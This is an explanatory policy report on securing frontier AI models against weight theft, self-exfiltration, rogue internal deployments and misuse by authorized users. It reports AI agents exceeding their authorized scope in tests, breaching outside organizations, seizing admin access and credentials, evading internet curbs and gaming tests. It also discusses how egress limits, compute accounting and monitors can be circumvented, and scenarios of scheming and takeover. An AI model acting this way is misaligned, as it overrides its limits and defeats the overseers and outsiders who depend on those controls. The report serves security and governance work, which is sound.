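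The standard forbids external connections to the protected network, whereas RAND had assumed that customers need frontier models to be available online. It's hard to see how a company could offer a model to the public in the usual way under these rules. They seem better suited to a model that a developer uses internally or considers too dangerous to release.

Some of the requirements may also be impossible to meet on time. The draft's open questions include whether suitable chips will be available and whether a company gains any real assurance by certifying its own facility.

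### How far developers have got

No one seems to claim that the industry has reached SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* introduces the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project working on the standard with developers, chip makers and security officials. According to the group, current best practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5. It thinks that, on the present path, the industry will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. The group therefore aims only to make American developers able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding that they need it.

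*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay by Nevo, who co-authored the RAND study, compared developers' public commitments with RAND's scale of security levels. Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo also judged that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states.

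Those commitments date from 2025 and describe plans, so a company's actual security may be better than its published minimum or worse than its documents suggest. RAND accepts that developers cannot responsibly publish everything about their defences, so outsiders would have to rely on independent tests. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which American intelligence agencies attack strategically important AI systems using methods that commercial testers can't copy, including attacks that begin with an insider's credentials.

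Developers have a strong commercial reason to protect weights that cost so much to produce. Nevo argues that they would still spend too little on security, because most of the harm from a stolen or tampered model would fall on other people, and because a company that invests heavily on its own may fall behind competitors that don't. Nevo therefore proposes that the government pay for research and pilot facilities, and eventually for secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

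### Limiting how much data can leave

Egress limiting, which caps the total amount of data that can leave a data centre, works against many kinds of theft at once. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. A defence against stolen passwords doesn't stop a thief who exploits a software flaw, but an egress limit constrains both kinds of thief because both have to send the file out through the same connection.

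Because frontier models are so large, the limit can make theft very slow. If a model has N weights, each weight takes b bytes, and the connection carries r bytes a second, copying the model out takes

t = N × b / r

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Stealing a copy would take about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes a second, or 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second.

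Whether 11.6 days is long enough depends on how quickly the developer would notice. If the security team finds the intruder within a week, the intruder gets only part of the file. But if an intruder can stay hidden for two years, as RAND's account of state attackers suggests, they could copy the model out more than 60 times at 1 megabyte a second. Keeping a terabyte from leaving in that time would require a limit of about 16 kilobytes a second.

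Even that limit is too high. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that a thief may be able to compress the weights first, so a limit needs a safety margin. If compression made the file four times smaller (an illustrative figure), the limit for the same two years would fall to about 4 kilobytes a second.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data is difficult because legitimate users share the connection. Suppose 10,000 people are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one) and four bytes per token. Together they need 2 megabytes a second, enough to transfer a terabyte in less than six days. A limit of 16 kilobytes a second would leave room for only about 80 of them.

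Developers can narrow this gap by sending out less data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that compression helps the defender more than the thief, because ordinary language compresses extremely well and model weights generally do not. It also suggests having the most capable model only answer short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text for users. The SL5 standard contains similar ideas, such as removing the model's working notes from its answers before they leave the enclave, or sending out only the plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model carry it out.

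The standard calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if other defences fail and nobody notices the theft. It openly assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. A model with 10 billion weights at one byte each would take 2.8 hours to copy out at 1 megabyte a second. For models of that size, the standard's approach could require a developer to find other protection. The draft does not yet specify a limit for any size of model.

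*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses egress limits, which restrict outbound data. It recommends combining them with strict identity checks for privileged users and a rule that the server may send messages only in response to incoming ones.

### What the limit does not stop

The limit on data leaving by cable does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and under the SL5 standard, large transfers between sites travel on encrypted physical media. Guards, searches and a rule that two people must be present have to cover that route. The limit also does not help if another copy of the weights sits on a less protected system, which RAND lists as a separate attack vector. A developer therefore needs to know where all its copies are to tell whether the limit protects the weights.

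The limit also has to let ordinary answers through, and someone can collect those answers and use them to train another model to behave similarly, which RAND calls distillation. The new model may be worse than the original, but making it doesn't require moving the weights. The limit doesn't prevent misuse of the model where it already is, or unauthorized copying that stays within the company.

### Know-how is harder to contain than a file

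A competitor or a foreign state might not need the weights if it could learn how to produce equally good ones. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), examines how a developer could protect algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who steals two years of insights could train a comparable model with an eighth of the computing power.

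Insights are harder to protect than weights, which can be kept on a few guarded servers. Insights are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and a rival may learn an important one from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. An egress limit designed to stop a terabyte from leaving won't stop a few lines of code.

The study, which follows the earlier RAND framework, identifies 44 attack vectors in nine categories and defines five insight security levels, one for each category of attacker. The experts it consulted rated human routes, especially those that exploit weaknesses in staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every category of attacker, including the weakest. Careless disclosure by an employee, for example at a conference, may do as much damage as spying.

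The main defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that few people know the whole of any important technique. Levels 1 and 2 add little to what well-run companies already do. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, programmes against insider threats and separate network segments. At levels 4 and 5, a developer might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, keep them in isolated facilities and vet them to government standards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to hurt productivity more than protecting weights would, because it affects people's daily work. They leave each organization to decide which insights justify these measures, and accept that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

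Losing know-how affects the safety of a particular model less directly than losing its weights. The thief still has to gather data, pay for training and run it successfully, and the result is a new model whose aims come from its own training. But the original developer's control protocol doesn't cover that model, and the stolen know-how lets the thief build it sooner. AI may also make it easier to work out whatever the thief didn't obtain. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) raises the concern that if coding agents can rebuild a withheld specialized biology model from partial public information, withholding it protects less than its developer hoped.

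### Could a model copy itself and keep running?

A self-exfiltrated copy needs somewhere to run. AISI tests some of the necessary skills with a set of evaluations called RepliBench, which covers obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto new computers and keeping it there. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

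AISI nevertheless considered models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tasks simplify what a model would have to do, and a real attempt would require many steps in a row without anyone noticing. The best models did well at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled with the later ones, especially keeping access to the new computers.

The 60% result also doesn't mean a 60% chance of escape, because RepliBench tests tasks separately rather than as a whole sequence. If a model had to complete five steps and had an independent 60% chance at each, it would finish the sequence about 8% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real steps aren't independent and a model might get several attempts. AISI designed the tests mainly to provide evidence that a model can't replicate on its own, arguing that a model that can't do all the component tasks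 probably can't. Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones, and the rise in scores since 2023 has removed much of the reassurance that low scores once gave.

The figures are also more than a year old. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic published research in which small models completed many of the steps of replication and some stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. This goes further than AISI's tests, which used separate tasks and were also simpler than the real world.

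Neither set of results gives the probability that a model would exfiltrate itself from a well-guarded developer. Replication skills matter most once the weights are out. Moving a terabyte through a tightly limited connection is a different problem from installing a much smaller model on a poorly defended computer. The results also don't show whether a model would try to exfiltrate itself. To estimate this part of the risk, a developer needs evidence about its own network and its own model. The replication tests can then help it judge what might happen if a copy escaped.

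### If open-weight models are only months behind

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that theft matters much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. On this view, anyone will soon be able to do with a free download whatever a thief could do with a stolen model today, and the billions that SL5 would cost might be better spent preparing for that. RAND accepts part of this argument, since it sees no further value in guarding particular copies of a model's weights once the developer has published them.

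The objection also applies to the bound on total risk, whose weights term counts every catastrophe involving a stolen copy, including some that would have happened anyway a few months later with an open-weight model. Better security would therefore prevent fewer catastrophes than the term counts.

Defenders of weight security reply that a few months can matter a great deal. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious people can use it in practice. Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding security flaws. If only its developer has the weights, software companies can use the model to find and repair flaws in their software before an equally good open-weight model appears. A thief who has the weights from the start can attack before those flaws are repaired.

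An intruder who remained in the developer's network could steal each new model as it appeared, and would then stay at the frontier instead of a few months behind it.

A stolen model can be run without its safeguards, but so can an open-weight model of equal ability. The loss of safeguards therefore matters in the months before such a model is released, when the stolen copy may be the only version of that capability running without them. Open-weight models may also lag further behind in a particular dangerous skill than they do on average, especially if their developers take care to leave it out. AISI reports early evidence that removing harmful data before training can keep a model from learning such skills while preserving useful abilities, though it remains unclear how well the technique works in practice.

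The objection applies least to self-exfiltration, because the danger there comes from the particular model's aims. A misaligned copy is no less dangerous when a safe open-weight model of similar ability is available.

The sceptic is right that weight security only delays the spread of a model's capabilities. AISI itself expects the cost of building a model with any given capability to keep falling, so other people will eventually have it whether or not anyone steals the original. How much a developer should spend on the delay depends on how long it lasts and what defenders do with it. A delay of several months could justify a large expense if defenders used it to repair software and strengthen other defences. If open-weight models came within weeks of the frontier, SL5 would be much harder to justify as a protection against misuse, and the case for it would depend more on keeping a possibly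 misaligned model where its overseers can still shut it down.

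## Rogue AI deployments inside the developer's own systems

A misaligned model could escape its developer's oversight without leaving the developer's computers. In a rogue internal deployment, AI agents run on those computers without authorization and outside the developer's safety measures. Monitors and reviewers never check these agents' work, and a limit on outgoing data doesn't prevent the deployment because the weights never leave the developer's network.

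A rogue copy would have some advantages over a stolen one. It would not need outside computers, because the developer's data centres already run the model and may have room for thousands more copies. It may also be able to reach the code and training data for the next model, as well as the monitoring software. An agent that gained control of the monitoring software could hide other agents' work as well as its own.

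The developer owns the machines that a rogue deployment inside its systems runs on, and can switch them off. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by a non-profit that tests AI models, points out that stopping internal use also stops the risks from that use, while someone can still steal the weights of a model that nobody is using. But a developer can only shut down a deployment it knows about, so the risk depends heavily on how soon it notices.

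### Internal use before release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), an Apollo Research report, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. Developers use their most advanced systems internally first. The company's staff, and sometimes its other AI systems, have access that no customer has, and they apply the new system to the company's most valuable work, including research on the next model. The internal version may also have different safeguards and permissions from the one the company later sells.

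Stix and colleagues expect this gap between internal and public use to grow. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company that automates their work can get ahead of its rivals and use that lead to extend it. The company may then prefer to keep its best system to itself, possibly for as long as the system is in service. They acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use their models internally, so the forecast is based more on companies' incentives than on what companies are known to do.

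Companies and outside evaluators have mostly tested models for safety shortly before public release. METR argues that this schedule suits products that mainly endanger their customers. But a powerful model can endanger the public before it has any customers, because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue its own aims while the company uses it for research. A test that comes after months of internal use cannot prevent harm during those months.

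METR considers testing before release necessary but insufficient. It recommends that developers also forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, test it for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and monitor how they use it internally. It also recommends that they publish their policies for doing this and protect employees who report violations.

OpenAI supplied an example in July 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave a limited number of staff access to a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations. The system arguably worked, because a small group found the problems before the public encountered them, but the example also shows that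 a model can pass its tests and still be unready for internal use. The developer therefore has to treat the first weeks of internal use as part of testing, with few users, narrow permissions and close monitoring.

### Two routes to catastrophe

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two ways that internal deployment could end in disaster. One is loss of control through automated AI research. In this scenario, a company uses an AI system to do research, and perhaps to replace some of its safety researchers, without knowing that the system is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. The work gives the system computing power, access to code and influence over future models. If the system uses that influence to make its successors share its goals, replacing it with a newer model no longer solves the problem.

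A scheming system could attempt some of this within its authorized job, where the control protocol still applies, but a rogue deployment would run without that monitoring. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that use computing power intended for experiments to do dangerous research of their own. It also considers whether agents might compromise the servers themselves, which would be harder to discover because the developer would no longer know what code its machines were running.

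The other route is an undetected concentration of power. If a company automates its AI research and progress accelerates sharply, it might acquire extraordinary capabilities before governments or the public hear of them. Stix and colleagues think this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly. It could happen even without misalignment, because the AI system might be doing exactly what its owners ask. Executives who misuse internal systems have authorized access to them, but secrecy makes the problem worse by keeping outsiders from noticing in time to object.

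Both routes are more dangerous if AI systems can improve AI systems quickly, which is the most disputed premise. Clymer and colleagues call their hypotheses about rapid self-improvement speculative and say they are highly uncertain whether it will happen. A slower pace would give people more time to find a rogue deployment, but agents with access to a developer's servers could still sabotage safety research or steal data at today's rate of progress.

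### Rules for internal use

Stix and colleagues looked for models in industries that handle dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. Regulation there commonly includes risk assessments, limits on who may have access inside the organization, and disclosure of safety information to selected outsiders. Their recommendations for AI follow the same pattern:

- Extend the company's safety policy to internal deployment, and test for scheming before internal use begins.
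- Decide who may use the most advanced systems and for what, with access depending on need and possibly on security clearance.
- Create a technical team to monitor internal deployment and a separate board to oversee decisions about it.
- Tell selected staff and government agencies what the system can do and which safeguards apply to it.
- Prepare emergency plans with governments.

Each layer should cover gaps in the others. One weakness is that much of the scheme depends on the company's own leadership, since the company appoints the board, writes the access rules and decides what to disclose. Stix and colleagues say they addressed their recommendations to companies because the report's scope was limited, not because they think companies are the best place to intervene.

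Clymer and colleagues sought less ambitious measures that people with different outlooks could accept. They held a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government, and tied four recommendations to two thresholds.

A company reaches Threshold One when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then it should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe, even if agents do most of the work. It should also be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power.

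Threshold Two is reached when agents could rapidly improve, perhaps within a year, enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this with less than 100 times the computing power used to train a frontier model and with help from only a handful of people. By then, the developer should be promptly telling its government about potentially catastrophic risks, including those it finds in internal agents, and its security should withstand theft by well-funded attackers, insiders and the AI itself. The thresholds are meant to aid communication and are not binding. Clymer and colleagues warn that most of the measures take more than two years to prepare.

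Checking how agents use computing power is the measure that addresses rogue deployments most directly, because agents need processors to run and a company can count its processors. But the accounting has to be precise. Consider a hypothetical company that owns 200,000 AI chips and can account for 99% of their use. The remaining 1% is equivalent to 2,000 chips, enough to run 40,000 agents if each chip can run 20 at once. A company that looks only for large discrepancies could miss a rogue deployment with more agents than the company has employees.

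The records also have to be trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues want these tools to withstand AI agents' attempts to subvert them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. It would help to keep the records on a separate system that no AI agent has permission to change. The developer also needs a plan for restricting or shutting down the agents once it finds something suspicious.

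### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their agents had broken into computer systems. The most serious case began with tests of hacking ability at OpenAI and ended in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds details from OpenAI's technical report.

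| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission | The observation did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage of an internal service | The security team repaired the service, and evaluations resumed |
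| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and a security alert flagged unusual activity | Staff investigated and began stopping the evaluations |
| 20–21 July | Investigators connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

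Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behaviour for OpenAI and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI noticed the 11 July break-in eight days after it happened, but had seen the first signs of trouble about eight weeks before it began stopping the runs.

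This was an authorized run that exceeded its scope. OpenAI's staff had started the evaluations and knew that the models were running, but not what they were doing. It still came close to a rogue internal deployment. The agents gained control of the research cluster and read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. According to Axios, a second model in a separate run then used access that earlier agents had left behind, so stopping one run would not have removed all the access it had gained. Much the same access would have helped agents that were trying to stay on OpenAI's computers. In its account, OpenAI attributes the behaviour mainly to attempts to cheat on the tests, and does not describe agents setting up lasting copies of themselves.

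The monitoring failed mainly because OpenAI did not run it on the evaluations in question. The company already had software that read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both figures come from OpenAI's own tests after the event, when it knew what to look for. Even so, the case fits a problem that METR described in 2025, in which a company protects its customers with good safeguards but leaves them out of its own experiments.

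OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by unauthorized means, which may have made the behaviour more common. It quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused some training. It now requires reasoning to be monitored in all training and evaluation where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June might have had to stop the run if the alert had counted as one of the most severe.

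### The Medicare portal, the September run and Anthropic's breaches

The July investigation led OpenAI to discover an earlier breach. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. The agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test of its capabilities, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days later, on 11 August, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian agency responsible, in an email to a public mailbox.

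The damage seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, although the government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. The government's systems had also failed to detect the intrusion, and the investigation will examine that failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). This too was an authorized run that exceeded its scope. It was further from a rogue internal deployment than the July case, because the agent intruded on somebody else's computers and is not known to have set up anything on OpenAI's.

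In September, again during an authorized training run, a research model gained limited internet access that OpenAI had not intended it to have. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) dates the event to 20 September. OpenAI stopped the run and suspended training of its most capable models. It resumed that training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By these dates, OpenAI responded on the day of the incident.

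Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the evaluations dated back to April and that malicious code from one model ran on 15 systems. Three months or more passed between the earliest of these evaluations and the disclosure. The tests were authorized but went beyond their limits, and they harmed outsiders. Axios reports that Meta has disclosed a similar problem in its own testing.

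These cases show that agents can act outside their developer's intentions for days or weeks before anyone stops them, even when the developer started the run and has records of it. None of the cases is a confirmed rogue internal deployment, and an agent running without authorization would probably be harder to find.

The public list of incidents is also incomplete. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In one episode, OpenAI publicly disclosed that its agents had written to outside websites only after independent researchers found about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company has since promised a framework for such disclosures.

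### Reports that rate the risk low

In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, where sabotage means misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine pathways, including "persistent rogue internal deployment", and concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion for all nine pathways. METR read the unredacted report, obtained written answers and interviewed key employees. It thought the redactions in the public version were justified. An earlier draft of the review raised six significant issues, and the final version raised three, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

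Anthropic's case relied on three general claims about Opus 4. METR accepted the first, that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. It mostly accepted the other two, that the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. But METR thought the report might be overconfident about the reliability of monitoring, because a model could in theory do a good deal of simple misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely, and its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities kept it from changing its conclusion.

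METR also disputed Anthropic's view that a misaligned model would have little reason to hide its abilities. Anthropic had argued that a model that seemed unreliable would get less work and fewer permissions, and so fewer chances for sabotage. METR replied that a misaligned model might prefer to mislead researchers about how fast AI was improving while it waited for a better opportunity.

The review is good evidence that the risk from those two models was low in 2025. It applies poorly to newer models, because much of its argument depended on the two models' limited capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents sustained an intrusion for days and shared their findings with one another. A developer who wants to call the risk low today has to rely more on the model's aims, monitoring and security, and METR had doubts about the first two.

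Other evidence from 2026 is somewhat reassuring. The agents in the July case were conspicuous and even crashed a service, and OpenAI reports that some declined to take part. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and there is no sign that they had planned to take over the company's computers. But agents can gain dangerous access without planning a takeover. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

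Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune (2026), the investigation was limited to roughly the week of the breach and excluded the separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. That compromise matters most for judging how close the agents came to a rogue internal deployment. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) expressed concern at reports that the company had restricted independent auditing.

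In tests during OpenAI's September pause, teams of the company's own agents found previously unknown weaknesses in the research environments, some of which let them move between systems. OpenAI told the Tribune that the teams found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers told Reuters that they had not verified the repairs.

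### Which laws reach internal use

Many AI laws place duties on companies that "deploy" a system or put it on the market, so whether those duties cover internal use depends on how these terms are defined. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. They found that in most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use. But where internal use is not explicitly included, a company can adopt the narrower reading until a regulator or a court rejects it.

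Whether the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers internal deployment is debatable. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes a memorandum in which the organization sets out arguments that it does, along with possible exceptions and objections. Apollo Research campaigns for rules on internal deployment, so its memorandum is advocacy, not a settled account of the law.

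OpenAI has called for California to amend SB 53, its frontier AI safety law, to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. This suggests that OpenAI does not read the current law as already requiring such monitoring. OpenAI's own Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models only for the risk that they circumvent oversight, so it would apply to a rogue internal deployment but not necessarily to a test that harms outsiders.

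The wording of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 raises similar issues. A law can mention internal use and still do little about it if its duties begin only at release, if it exempts research and testing, or if companies need not report an incident until somebody has been seriously hurt. Reporting deadlines also matter, because a government cannot investigate or warn other possible victims until it hears of an incident. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for 30 days before it told Australia.

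Governments also need a way to see what happens before release. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the British and American AI institutes assessed models only before external deployment and had no way to track models that companies used internally. They suggested continuous evaluation of internal models, interviews with technical staff, and possibly new powers to intervene quickly. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a duty to test models before release would not have applied to it.

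## Misuse by people with authorized access

An AI system that follows every instruction can still cause a catastrophe if the person instructing it wants one. Control protocols offer little protection against this because they are designed to guard against the model, on the assumption that the people operating it are trustworthy.

Suppose the manager in charge of the billing program asks the coding agent to divert a few pence from every payment to an account he controls, and describes this as a processing fee. The agent writes the code. The monitor compares the change with the request and raises no alert because they match. The manager then approves the change, as his job allows him to. Making the agent more obedient would only make this theft easier.

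The protocol still helps a little. A monitor that looks for harm regardless of who requested the work might flag the strange account, and limits on what the agent can do also limit anyone who acts through it. But the manager may be able to dismiss the alert or widen the agent's permissions, which the agent could not do for itself. He also has an easier task than an insider who steals the weights, because he can use the company's computers and doesn't have to smuggle out a large file.

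### From customer to government client

How much harm an authorized user can do depends on what that person can change and on who would notice.

| Level of access | What the person can change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The instructions, and the data and tools connected to the model | The developer's misuse monitors, and the victims |
| Employee | Depending on the job, the training data, the code, the safeguards or the model's standing instructions | Colleagues who review the work, and security staff who read the logs |
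| Executive | Who has access, which checks apply and who carries them out | The board, senior staff, outside auditors and whistleblowers |
| Government client | The purposes for which its staff use the model, often on networks closed to the developer | Its own lawyers and inspectors, legislators and courts |

The best-documented case involves customers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation while the attackers posed as a cybersecurity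 firm doing defensive tests, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

A group that lied about its identity may have had no right to use the product, but its requests resembled those of a legitimate customer. Real security firms also look for weaknesses in other people's networks. Unlike spies, they have the network owner's consent, but a model can't verify that from the conversation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) notes that some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions. A developer can look for such patterns across a customer's sessions and close the account. Anthropic disrupted this campaign, although the public account of the extent of Claude's role and the company's response comes mainly from Anthropic itself.

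An employee who changes a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, can affect every customer at once. In May 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, acknowledged that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt. Such an edit doesn't require retraining the model. A company can guard against it as it would against a bad code change, by having a second person review every edit before it takes effect. Forethought reports that some employees also have access to models with few safety guardrails because they need them for research.

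There seems to be no well-documented public case of an AI company's chief executive secretly using a model for personal ends. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, since few people would know if an executive had succeeded. The concern about executives therefore rests on an argument about their powers. Forethought expects that a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access to the most capable models, citing reasons such as productivity or legal liability, and that employees would find this hard to prevent.

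### The dispute over Claude's military uses

A government client usually has less power over the model than the developer's engineers do, but far more power over what the model's work leads to. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's rules let the defence department use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

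These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used the model. The government version of Claude included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk and banned defence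 contractors from doing business with it.

In August the district court held one of the two designations unlawful, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which rested on a different statute, by two votes to one (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

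The two sides argued about possible uses, so the dispute is not evidence that the department misused Claude. It does show that a developer may see little of how others use its model. If officials had broken the two rules, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone in the government or from the press.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

The most serious worry about authorized users is that a few of them could use AI to seize control of a country. Forethought argues that this could happen even in an established democracy, and that the people best placed to attempt it are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Its argument depends on AI systems surpassing the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. In April 2025 Forethought acknowledged that people disagreed widely about whether and when such systems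 would arrive, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

Forethought identifies three developments that would make a coup easier given such systems. One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. A leader whose soldiers and officials were obedient AI systems would not have to persuade anyone. The leader would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest did not intervene.

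Historically, rulers have depended on other people, and more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Two other claims are forecasts: that AI will replace soldiers and officials, and that institutions will let one person command the replacements. Forethought expects public scrutiny to push institutions instead towards systems that put the law first, but fears that a crisis or a determined leader could overcome that pressure, particularly where the law is unclear.

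The military dispute only partly supports this forecast. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so political leaders do push to remove developers' restrictions. But the clause still limits use to what the law allows, and a model that performs any lawful task for a department is still far from one that obeys a single man.

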